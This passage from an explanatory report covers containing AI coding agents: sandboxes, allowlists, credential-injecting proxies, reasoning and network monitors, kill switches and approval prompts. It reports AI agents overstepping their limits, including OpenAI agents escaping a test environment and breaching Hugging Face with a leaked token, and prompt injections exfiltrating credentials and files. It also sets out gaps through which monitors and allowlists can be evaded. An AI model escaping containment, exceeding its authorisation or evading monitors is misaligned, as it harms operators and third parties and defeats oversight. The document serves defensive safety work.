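The agent can also work with no credential at all. A program in the sandbox sends its request without a key, and a proxy outside (a service that relays traffic) checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request. An ordinary proxy cannot do this for encrypted web requests, because it relays the encrypted data without being able to read or modify it. Anthropic describes two solutions. The proxy can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which works only if programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. Or the agent can call a custom tool, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. A proxy that decrypts traffic is convenient, but it handles every secret in readable form, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

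Such a proxy can also check what the agent is using a credential for. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the web version of Claude Code gives the Git program in the sandbox a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the request, including whether the agent is pushing to the branch the user configured, and only then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub. This check matters because hiding a key prevents theft but not misuse. If a proxy added the database password to every query, the agent could delete the customer table without learning the password.

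In Anthropic's internal test with the pasted prompt, either a file rule that hid the credentials folder or a network rule that blocked the unknown address would have stopped the leak. Better judgement might not have stopped it, since Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would also have sent the credentials.

Hiding the file is the more robust control in practice because it does not depend on anyone's judgement. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files outside the project but denies them network access, so protection would have depended on the network rule. The sandbox can also ask the user whether to allow a new destination, and an employee who trusted the prompt might have said yes. During the investigation, staff shared the prompt on the company's internal chat, which created another risk because other agents read that chat. After someone noticed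 this, they added a marker to show whether any agent had picked up the prompt.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. An agent with open network access can send out whatever it can read, and if its file access is unrestricted, it can alter the system around the sandbox to regain network access. The argument is sound, but Anthropic also says that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated", which is overstated if the sandbox allows any network destination.

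### From no network to a filtered one

The simplest network policy is to allow no network access. A container with no network interface cannot look up a hostname or open a connection, and the operator has no list of exceptions to misconfigure. This suits work that needs nothing from outside, such as running tests when all the libraries are already installed.

Most coding tasks need at least a few downloads. The operator can permit these with an allowlist of destinations and deny all other connections by default. Omissions from an allowlist are easier to notice than omissions from a blocklist, because a missing necessary site breaks a task and people complain, while a missing dangerous site has no effect until an agent uses it.

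METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, runs those tests on a platform called Hawk. METR's documentation page *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that, by default, a sandbox can reach only the cluster's name service and the other containers in the same test. *Isolation Levels* describes two settings for allowing more access. At "standard", the task's definition sets which outside hosts the agent can reach. At "strict", the person who launches the run decides, and Hawk will not start a task that is configured for internet access if the run allows none. Strict also removes privileges from the containers and normally runs them under gVisor or in a microVM.

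It is sensible to let the person who launches the run make this decision, because that person may not have written the task. But if the launcher names some hosts and forgets one that the task needs, Hawk drops that host without reporting an error. The connection then fails during the test, and an evaluator could mistake the result for a weakness of the model.

Suppose a strict run needs Python packages, and the launcher names the two hosts of the public Python package index. In the usual strict configuration, the traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox that applies several rules:

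- It accepts only those exact host names, on the normal web ports, and refuses to connect if a name leads to a private address.
- It forwards only requests that fetch something, with at most one byte of content, so package installation works and ordinary uploads fail.
- If the launcher also allows one of three large code-hosting sites, the agent can copy a project from it but cannot push changes back.
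- If the launcher has written a rule for it, the proxy adds a stored credential to matching requests and replaces any that the sandbox sent in the same place.
- It logs the requests it forwards, though the log can lose records.

Hawk also blocks the internal addresses where machines in Amazon's cloud get credentials, no matter what access the task requires. It keeps the key for the model out of the sandbox because a trusted program outside makes all the model calls.

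METR acknowledges several remaining gaps. The limit on uploads doesn't control what an agent writes into the address of a request, and some websites change something when they receive a simple fetch. If a site repeats a request's headers in its reply, the agent can read the credential the proxy added. Hawk's alternative microVM setup uses a different proxy, which lets the agent upload data to most permitted hosts. Allowing access to the whole internet usually removes the proxy, along with its log and its limit on uploads.

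Hawk's network rules don't cover tools that run outside the sandbox, such as a web search on the model provider's servers, so METR recommends treating such a tool as granting network access. Hawk also doesn't automatically test the network before a sensitive run, and users have to read the final configuration themselves.

The strict settings also break some ordinary work. Programs that ignore proxy settings, such as SSH and some Java software, cannot reach the named hosts. A browser with its own certificate store cannot open encrypted pages. Downloading an AI model from the sharing site Hugging Face requires two more host names than a user would expect.

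Coding agents constantly need package registries, but public registries accept uploads from strangers. The operator can instead run a local mirror, a server that keeps copies of packages, and let the sandbox connect to it but not to the public registry. The operator can then keep packages at fixed versions, scan them and leave out any that aren't needed.

The protection a mirror offers depends on how it gets its copies. If it downloads packages in advance, the agent has no path to the internet through it unless the agent breaks into the server. A mirror that fetches missing packages on request sends the agent's package choices to outside servers, and its internet connection makes it a more useful target for attack. In a 2026 OpenAI incident, a package service became a way out. Operators can avoid using a mirror by installing everything before the agent starts, but this fails when the agent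 needs something unexpected. The sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied suggest that such needs are common.

### What a permitted destination allows

Cowork's outgoing traffic was also limited by an allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot work without them. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this access to steal data. A malicious file in the user's work folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list, so the files got out even though every part of the sandbox worked as designed.

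Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a grant of everything an agent can do at that address, including uploading files to someone else's account. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe places to send traffic. The company fixed the flaw by adding another proxy in the virtual machine, which forwards requests to Anthropic only if they carry the machine's own session token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The new proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other pages for the agent.

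The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from a request by any other customer. The proxy solves the problem for an agent that is merely following bad instructions, but like other controls inside the virtual machine, it might not work against an agent that gained root access.

An allowlist may not reliably restrict where traffic goes. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox runtime normally relies on the host name that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts that are not on the list, and recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic where this risk matters. If the developer allows a large code-hosting site so that the agent can download files, the agent could also publish her source code there, unless the proxy distinguishes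 downloads from uploads.

### Browser agents and web requests

Access is harder to limit for agents that operate a web browser. The user is already logged in, so the agent can do whatever the user can do on each site. Rules about clicks are nearly useless because a click at the same position might open an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking direct navigation to a site does not work well either. In a preliminary test reported in *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent that could not open a site directly found it through a search engine and clicked the result.

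Meng and colleagues apply their rules to the requests the browser sends. A click that changes something on a website normally produces a request to the site's servers, and the request has a definite meaning, such as "add this key to the account". Their system, a browser extension, works in several steps:

1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order.
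2. The developers or another trusted party write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it on a condition, for example that the order costs no more than a set amount.
3. A language model chooses the smallest set of policies that fits the user's task. It works from the user's request and the policy descriptions, never from web pages, so a malicious page cannot influence the choice.
4. The user confirms the choice, and the extension blocks everything else.

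The system can count requests as well. Without a count, an agent with a $50 limit could place two orders of $49 each.

Three leading models chose the right policies in 94% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the type of website. They were less reliable at filling in details such as the spending limit, with 81% to 97% correct on shopping tasks. To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted harmful actions on GitLab, a code-hosting site, under a policy that allowed only reading and writing issues (discussion threads about bugs). The extension blocked all 12 scripts. A series of page visits took 7.25% to 15% longer with the extension, and the delay increased with the length of the sitemap.

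The 12 blocked attacks show that the extension enforces its policy, but every one of them needed an action the policy already prohibited. An agent with permission to comment on an issue could still paste a password into the comment. Adoption is another obstacle, because the approach depends on websites to write their own sitemaps and keep them up to date. Meng and colleagues wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 functions, and argue that this is about as much work as writing ordinary technical documentation. That may be true for one site, but an agent that browses freely visits many. The approach is much better suited to a company that wants an agent to use a few known websites than to general browsing. Gateways apply similar rules to individual tool calls rather than web requests.

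### Three policies for the login repair

The developer could apply these controls to her coding agent more or less strictly. In all three policies below, the harness runs outside the sandbox, so the model's provider still receives whatever the agent reads.

| | Project only | Filtered network | Sealed copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files | The project folder, read-write | The project folder, read-write, without secrets and with hooks protected | A disposable copy without secrets |
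| Credentials | Any that the project contains | None inside; the proxy adds a read-only token for the company's private packages | None |
| Network | Any destination | Public and private package registries, downloads only | A local mirror with approved packages |
| What the agent can still reach | The source code, any passwords in the project and the whole internet, perhaps including the customer database | The source code and the registries, with a little data able to leave in the addresses it requests | The copy and the mirror |
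| Work it can no longer do | Use her cloud keys, change tools elsewhere on the laptop, push code with her personal key | Also: read documentation online, push a branch, test against the live database | Also: install an unapproved package, change the real project directly |

Under the project-only policy, an agent following the pasted prompt from Anthropic's test would find no cloud credentials, because her home folder isn't mounted. A similar prompt could still get the agent to send the source code and the database password to any server. The filtered policy removes the password and blocks the upload. The agent could try to hide data in its package requests, but that would mostly help someone who can read the registry's logs.

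For the login repair, the filtered policy looks best. The agent can install the missing library, edit the code and run the tests, while the developer looks up documentation and pushes the finished branch herself. The sealed copy makes more sense for code from a stranger, or for an agent with strong hacking skills, where even a registry connection may be too risky. With the sealed copy, the agent's main way to affect anything outside the sandbox is through the changes she applies. If she applies them without reading them, the new code will run on her laptop with her permissions the next time she starts the application.

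## Monitoring a contained agent and stopping it

Even under the filtered policy, file and network rules don't show the developer what her agent does with the access it has, and they may give no warning when they fail. Operators therefore add a monitor, which is a program or model that watches the agent's actions, reasoning or traffic and can raise an alarm or stop the run.

### What a monitor can see

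Suppose the missing library contains a malicious set-up script that reads a configuration file and tries to connect to an unfamiliar server. What a monitor sees of this depends on where it sits:

| Record | Where the monitor sits | What it would show | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls and results | In the harness, outside the sandbox | The one-line command that installs the package, and whatever the installer prints | Anything the script does without printing it |
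| The model's written reasoning | With the model's provider, or in the harness if the provider passes the text on | Why the model wanted the package | The script, which the model never read |
| Network traffic | At the proxy or firewall outside the sandbox | The attempted connection and its destination | The reason for it, and the content unless the proxy decrypts it |
| Events on the host | In the host's kernel | The script starting and opening the configuration file | The reason for it, and most activity inside a virtual machine |

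Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working out what to do. It can reveal an agent's purpose before the agent acts on it, which the other records rarely do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's remark that using a leaked token there was "potentially outside intended scope". A network log would have shown only a request with a valid token. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that a weak monitor caught more of a strong agent's misbehaviour when it could read the agent's reasoning. Extra computing time also helped the monitor more when it had that access.

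Host events need the most interpretation, because installing one package can start many processes and open many files. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, tracks the process tree, the files those processes have open, the origin of the data in those files, and network calls. It then filters these events into more general descriptions. The engine also keeps track of past events, so rules can depend on them. For example, an operator could refuse a connection only if the process had already read a password file.

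OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes additional sensors on the company's hosts that look for unusual workloads and programs gaining privileges. The company is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate process needs to touch. Tripwire alerts are easy to interpret because almost any contact with a decoy is suspicious.

### Keeping the monitor and the off switch out of reach

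An agent with root access can edit a log stored as an ordinary file in its sandbox. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, argues that the subject of an audit must not control the audit log. He wants an independent process to record the agent's actions where the agent cannot write, in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones. This protects the record from the agent but not from a dishonest operator, a threat that cryptographically signed logs are meant to address.

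Monitoring also depends on records reaching the operator. The proxy log in METR's Hawk platform can lose entries, so a missing entry does not prove that nothing happened. An operator who depends on such a log should treat an unexplained gap as an alarm.

The off switch belongs outside the sandbox for the same reason. The harness can stop passing on the model's requests, but a program the agent started in the background will keep running until the host pauses or deletes the sandbox. Even then, a credential the agent has copied elsewhere will work until someone revokes it. Code placed on another company's server, as OpenAI's agents had done, is even harder to stop.

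### Blocking, live alerts and later review

A blocking monitor checks each action before allowing it to run. A live monitor lets the action run but raises an alarm while the agent is still working. A retrospective monitor reads the records afterwards. With the malicious set-up script, a blocking monitor could refuse the connection. A live alert might reach the developer after the configuration file had left her laptop but before the agent did anything else. She would at least learn from a review the next day which passwords to change.

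In the AISI study *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call blocking an agent's harmful actions a core approach to AI safety. Blocking delays every action and interrupts some legitimate work by mistake, so it makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo.

Anthropic also uses live inspection on what its agents read. In Claude Code and Cowork, proxies can check the result of a tool call before it reaches the model, and a small, fast model is enough to do this. Anthropic accepts the delay because a later review may find nothing wrong. If a hidden instruction has led the agent to send data somewhere, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. This is a good reason not to rely on a log of requests alone. If the operator also keeps the tool results and the model's reasoning, a reviewer might find the instruction, although the data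 will already have been sent.

Retrospective review doesn't slow the agent down and can look for behaviour nobody had thought of at the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such review. After learning that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside tests, the company ran automated monitors over transcripts of its own recent tests. In the tests that used its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to outside resources. It did find that models had used various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

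Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now says its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. A sample can show how common a behaviour is, but it is a poor way to catch a single serious breach.

### Anthropic's classifier for tests and training

In August 2026, Anthropic deployed a classifier in its internal cyber evaluations that looks for a model aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If that person responds slowly, Anthropic loses a test result, but the agent gets no extra time because the run has already stopped.

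Ending the whole task is drastic, but it suits evaluations, because an evaluator may run the same test thousands of times and can tolerate losing a few runs to false alarms. The developer would be less forgiving if her agent's login repair ended because the agent had looked at an unfamiliar network setting. The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code therefore has to make finer distinctions.

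Training needs a different version of the classifier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If flagged runs always ended with no reward, the model could learn to stop misbehaving or to misbehave in ways the classifier does not catch. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it did so. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an updated classifier.

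Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to continuously monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity. The evaluator has to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, and the monitor should alert a person and end the run if the model leaves that scope. The monitor needs the scope because the same action, such as breaking into a server, can be the assignment in one test and a serious incident in another.

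### OpenAI's rules for pausing a run

Before the July incident, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not in the evaluations that led to the incident. It now requires this monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For its more capable Astra models, it requires monitoring in every workload with tools.

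The monitors check reasoning, tool calls and longer sequences of activity for problems such as deception, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page security and research staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

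This rule calls for pausing a run when there is doubt, the opposite of what happened in June. On June 27, two weeks before the agents first compromised Hugging Face's systems, a network monitor alerted staff to unusual scanning inside the research environment. Staff traced it to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using an internal package service to exchange messages, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI is now defining which signs require escalation, who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it.

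Thirty minutes is a short time for staff to investigate, but an agent that runs 30 commands a minute could run 900 while they decide, or 1,800 if the notification also took its full half hour. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. It is also building tools to halt every run of a given workload, agent type or evaluation at once. These tools would have mattered in July because the agents shared what they found, so if one run had been stopped, the others could have continued its work.

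### What OpenAI's retrospective test supports

OpenAI tested its reasoning monitors on the records of the incident and concluded that the system it had deployed by late August would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky tool calls in its Codex product would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

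During the investigation, however, OpenAI had improved its monitor's recall, the share of bad behaviour it catches, for the kinds seen in this incident. The test is good evidence that the system would catch a similar incident, but weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind. It also assumes that a page would have led someone to stop the run, although the alert in June had not led anyone to do so.

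Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that operating an alarm across millions of runs is different from detecting misbehaviour in one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company has a million runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and its monitor catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Staff then receive about 1,000 false alarms and 9 real ones each day. If each false alarm takes 30 minutes to rule out, staff spend about 500 hours a day on false alarms.

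A company does not have to page a person for every flag, so Küsters goes too far in concluding that monitoring a model's reasoning offers little practical protection. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. Next come a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, before people respond. If two extra layers in the example each dismissed 90% of the false alarms that reached it, 10 a day would remain, but any real alarms they dismissed would also be lost.

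Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) questions OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor other models' reasoning. It cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, who complained that AI analysis of the incident was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. But monitoring is easier than investigating, because a monitor needs to recognise only one step serious enough to justify a pause, while an investigator has to reconstruct how the many agents involved influenced one another over several days. Greenblatt's complaint applies more directly to the investigative layers, which have to explain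 an alarm well enough for someone to dismiss it safely.

OpenAI now tests its monitors on simulated attacks as well as recorded incidents, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. Simulated attacks that the monitors' developers have not seen would address the problem of hindsight better than replaying the events of July again.

### The uncertain future of written reasoning

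Much of this depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in reasoning monitors alongside other safety methods, but warned that these would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might not last. They asked developers to consider how development decisions affect monitorability.

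If a developer rewards a model during training for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever it is about to do. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that supervising a model's reasoning step by step may improve its safety while making the reasoning less useful to a monitor. The Forum leaves open the possibility that such supervision will prove to be the right choice despite this difficult trade-off. Developers can also make the reasoning less reliable by accident. Anthropic works hard to avoid training on its model's reasoning, but it discovered that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so.

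AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties it depends on in tests of unreleased models since May 2026. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

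An operator would therefore be unwise to monitor only the model's written reasoning. A firewall records a connection regardless of what the model wrote beforehand. Network and host records may need more interpretation, but they will still be available if the reasoning becomes less informative.

### What a virtual machine hides from the security team

Strong isolation can make monitoring harder, because the boundary that confines an agent can also block the software meant to monitor it. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers, which checks programs and files for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor the agent. Cowork runs the agent in a virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single hypervisor process, and the security software cannot inspect what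 happens inside it.

Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork, though it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company could install a sensor in the guest virtual machine, but an agent that gained root access there could switch it off. A process sandbox or container leaves the agent's processes visible to software on the host, but provides a weaker boundary between the agent and the host.

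The network connection is the easiest place to recover some of the lost visibility. A proxy outside the virtual machine can monitor traffic live without opening a path into it, although it won't detect an agent damaging files in its work folder. A developer who moves her coding agent from a process sandbox to a virtual machine may unintentionally prevent her employer from monitoring it. Anthropic advises anyone building a product that runs agents in virtual machines to discuss this loss of visibility with customers' security teams early.

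### The federal key practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in October 2026. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI.

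Two of the practices concern detection. Operators should monitor for unexpected activity, and validate and secure the monitors themselves. Two more concern the response. Operators should collect, retain and analyse evidence, and mitigate and shut down the undesired activity.

The agencies also want operators to prepare for this in advance. Any network access an agent needs should go through a monitored gateway. Operators should write a policy for responding to defined scenarios, build the means to enforce it automatically, and have a quick way to block, contain or terminate an agent. They should also hold drills and agree on how to score the severity of an incident.

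The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so operators have to plan how to keep evidence. Deleting a sandbox after one use stops an agent from leaving files for the next one, but it can also destroy the record of what happened. The operator needs to store logs elsewhere as the agent works, and to take a snapshot of any sandbox that triggered an alarm before deleting it. In July, OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package service when it took the service offline.

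The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. Actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, so the credential theft in Anthropic's pasted-prompt exercise would not qualify. This distinction is useful for reporting but less useful for monitoring, because it is often unclear at the time why an agent is uploading a password file. Operators need to be able to stop the upload either way.

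*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies' guidance warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other models. The passage it quotes is about testing the controls, which the agencies want both people and AI systems to do. However, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies depend almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies' practices do not settle how to use AI monitors well, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas that need more work.

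According to Johnson, the guidance also asks executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Before agents resume work, the operator should verify and strengthen the containment. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, two days after discovering that agents had taken over its package service. By the next day, agents had found another way to reach the internet.

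## Approval prompts and escalation

Coding agents can pause before an action and ask the user to approve it, sometimes hundreds of times a day. These decisions are much smaller and more frequent than the decision to restart a suspended project, which falls to senior staff. Approval prompts were Claude Code's main defence when it launched.

### What triggers a question and what the answer changes

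At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval for any write, shell command or network connection. In the login repair, the developer would have had to approve four of the five steps, all except reading the two files. For Codex, OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox that limits what the agent can do and an approval policy that determines when it needs permission, for example to act outside the sandbox. Codex could therefore edit the code and run the tests without approval, but it would need approval to download the package.

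The prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, the prompt contributed to the harm by not showing what the command would do to the files. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

"Allow once" permits only the action on the screen. Codex users can also approve a type of action for the rest of the session. "Always allow" stores a rule, and later actions that match it run without a prompt. If the developer always allows commands that begin with "python" so that her tests can run, she has also allowed any program the agent writes in Python.

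Rules this broad are common. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks switched off.

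Users can find it harder to withdraw permission than to give it. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Once a user had let Cowork read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way in the app to revoke that access for the session, and an old session still had access when the user returned. In the Claude chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting did not always produce a prompt. Claude created an email draft without one, apparently because an automatic reviewer had inferred permission from the user's request.

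### Why consent has to come first

Claude Code also asks users whether they trust a project folder when they first open it. In the three flaws that Anthropic repaired, this question came too late. A project can include its own settings for the agent, including hooks that run automatically. In the most direct case, Claude Code read these settings at startup, before it showed the question. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project just to review it could have run the stranger's code, and answering "no" afterwards would not have undone its effects.

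Each fix delayed reading and running the project's configuration until the user had accepted the folder. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet, even if it feels local. Approval can also become outdated, because a remote tool may change its behaviour after the user approves it. Users can prevent this with a local tool by pinning its version.

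### How carefully people read the prompts

In Anthropic's usage data, people approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual actions. They evidently do object to some requests, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design.

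In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once in each session, swapped the text of an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support replacing approval prompts. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. That difference would not easily explain why refusals fell during a session, since the stakes were low throughout.

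People did better in a study without commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. One was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. Excluding that call, they approved about a third. The prompts were few and described actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, in plain language. Both features probably helped, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much.

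Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions carefully before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

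Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handled permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default; some chose more than one answer. These are self-reports, so actual attention may be lower. Almost all (98%) were more comfortable granting read-only access, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These preferences conflict when a project folder contains a database password, because an agent with read-only access to the folder can read the password.

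Many people stop answering approval prompts as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with interruptions rising from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This suits a long series of edits, but a deletion may finish before anyone notices it. Stepping in also becomes harder when several agents run at once.

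A sandbox can make many approval prompts unnecessary. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. The remaining prompts are more worth reading because they mostly concern actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

### Handing the question to a second model

Escalation sends a doubtful action to a person or a second model for a decision. In Claude Code's auto mode, the approver is usually a model. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan as of November 2026.

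Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system sorts actions. File reads, searches and actions that match a user's narrow rules run immediately. Edits inside the project, which the user can review through version control, also run immediately. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. Auto mode ignores standing rules that would let arbitrary code run, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.

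The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for approval, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

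Suppose auto mode assesses 10,000 actions, of which 100 are overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The 1% share is invented for the example, but the error rates are the ones Anthropic published:

| Stage | Overeager actions allowed, out of 100 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick decision alone | About 7 (6.6%) | About 840 (8.5%) |
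| Both stages | About 17 (17%) | About 40 (0.4%) |

The second stage lets through about ten more overeager actions and avoids about 800 unnecessary blocks. About a third of the 123 actions that the full system blocks are harmless. Those errors do little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the process if it is running without a user.

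The 17% rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

OpenAI's auto-review applies a similar idea only to actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. According to *Auto-review*, the feature changes who approves these actions but leaves the sandbox's limits in place. The reviewer is a separate Codex agent that can read tool results and occasionally runs read-only checks. If it refuses an action, the user can approve one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse it again.

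Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Of the remaining 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask a person about the other 3, so people had 3 questions to answer instead of 720. These numbers measure how much the system reduces interruptions, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It cannot catch harmful actions that the sandbox already permits, and testers found ways to mislead it.

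### What the second model doesn't know

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, however, and it is harder to decide whether to approve a command that could be right or wrong depending on the situation.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on requests that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because its classifier never checked edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between this figure and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads and do not consider the two figures contradictory.

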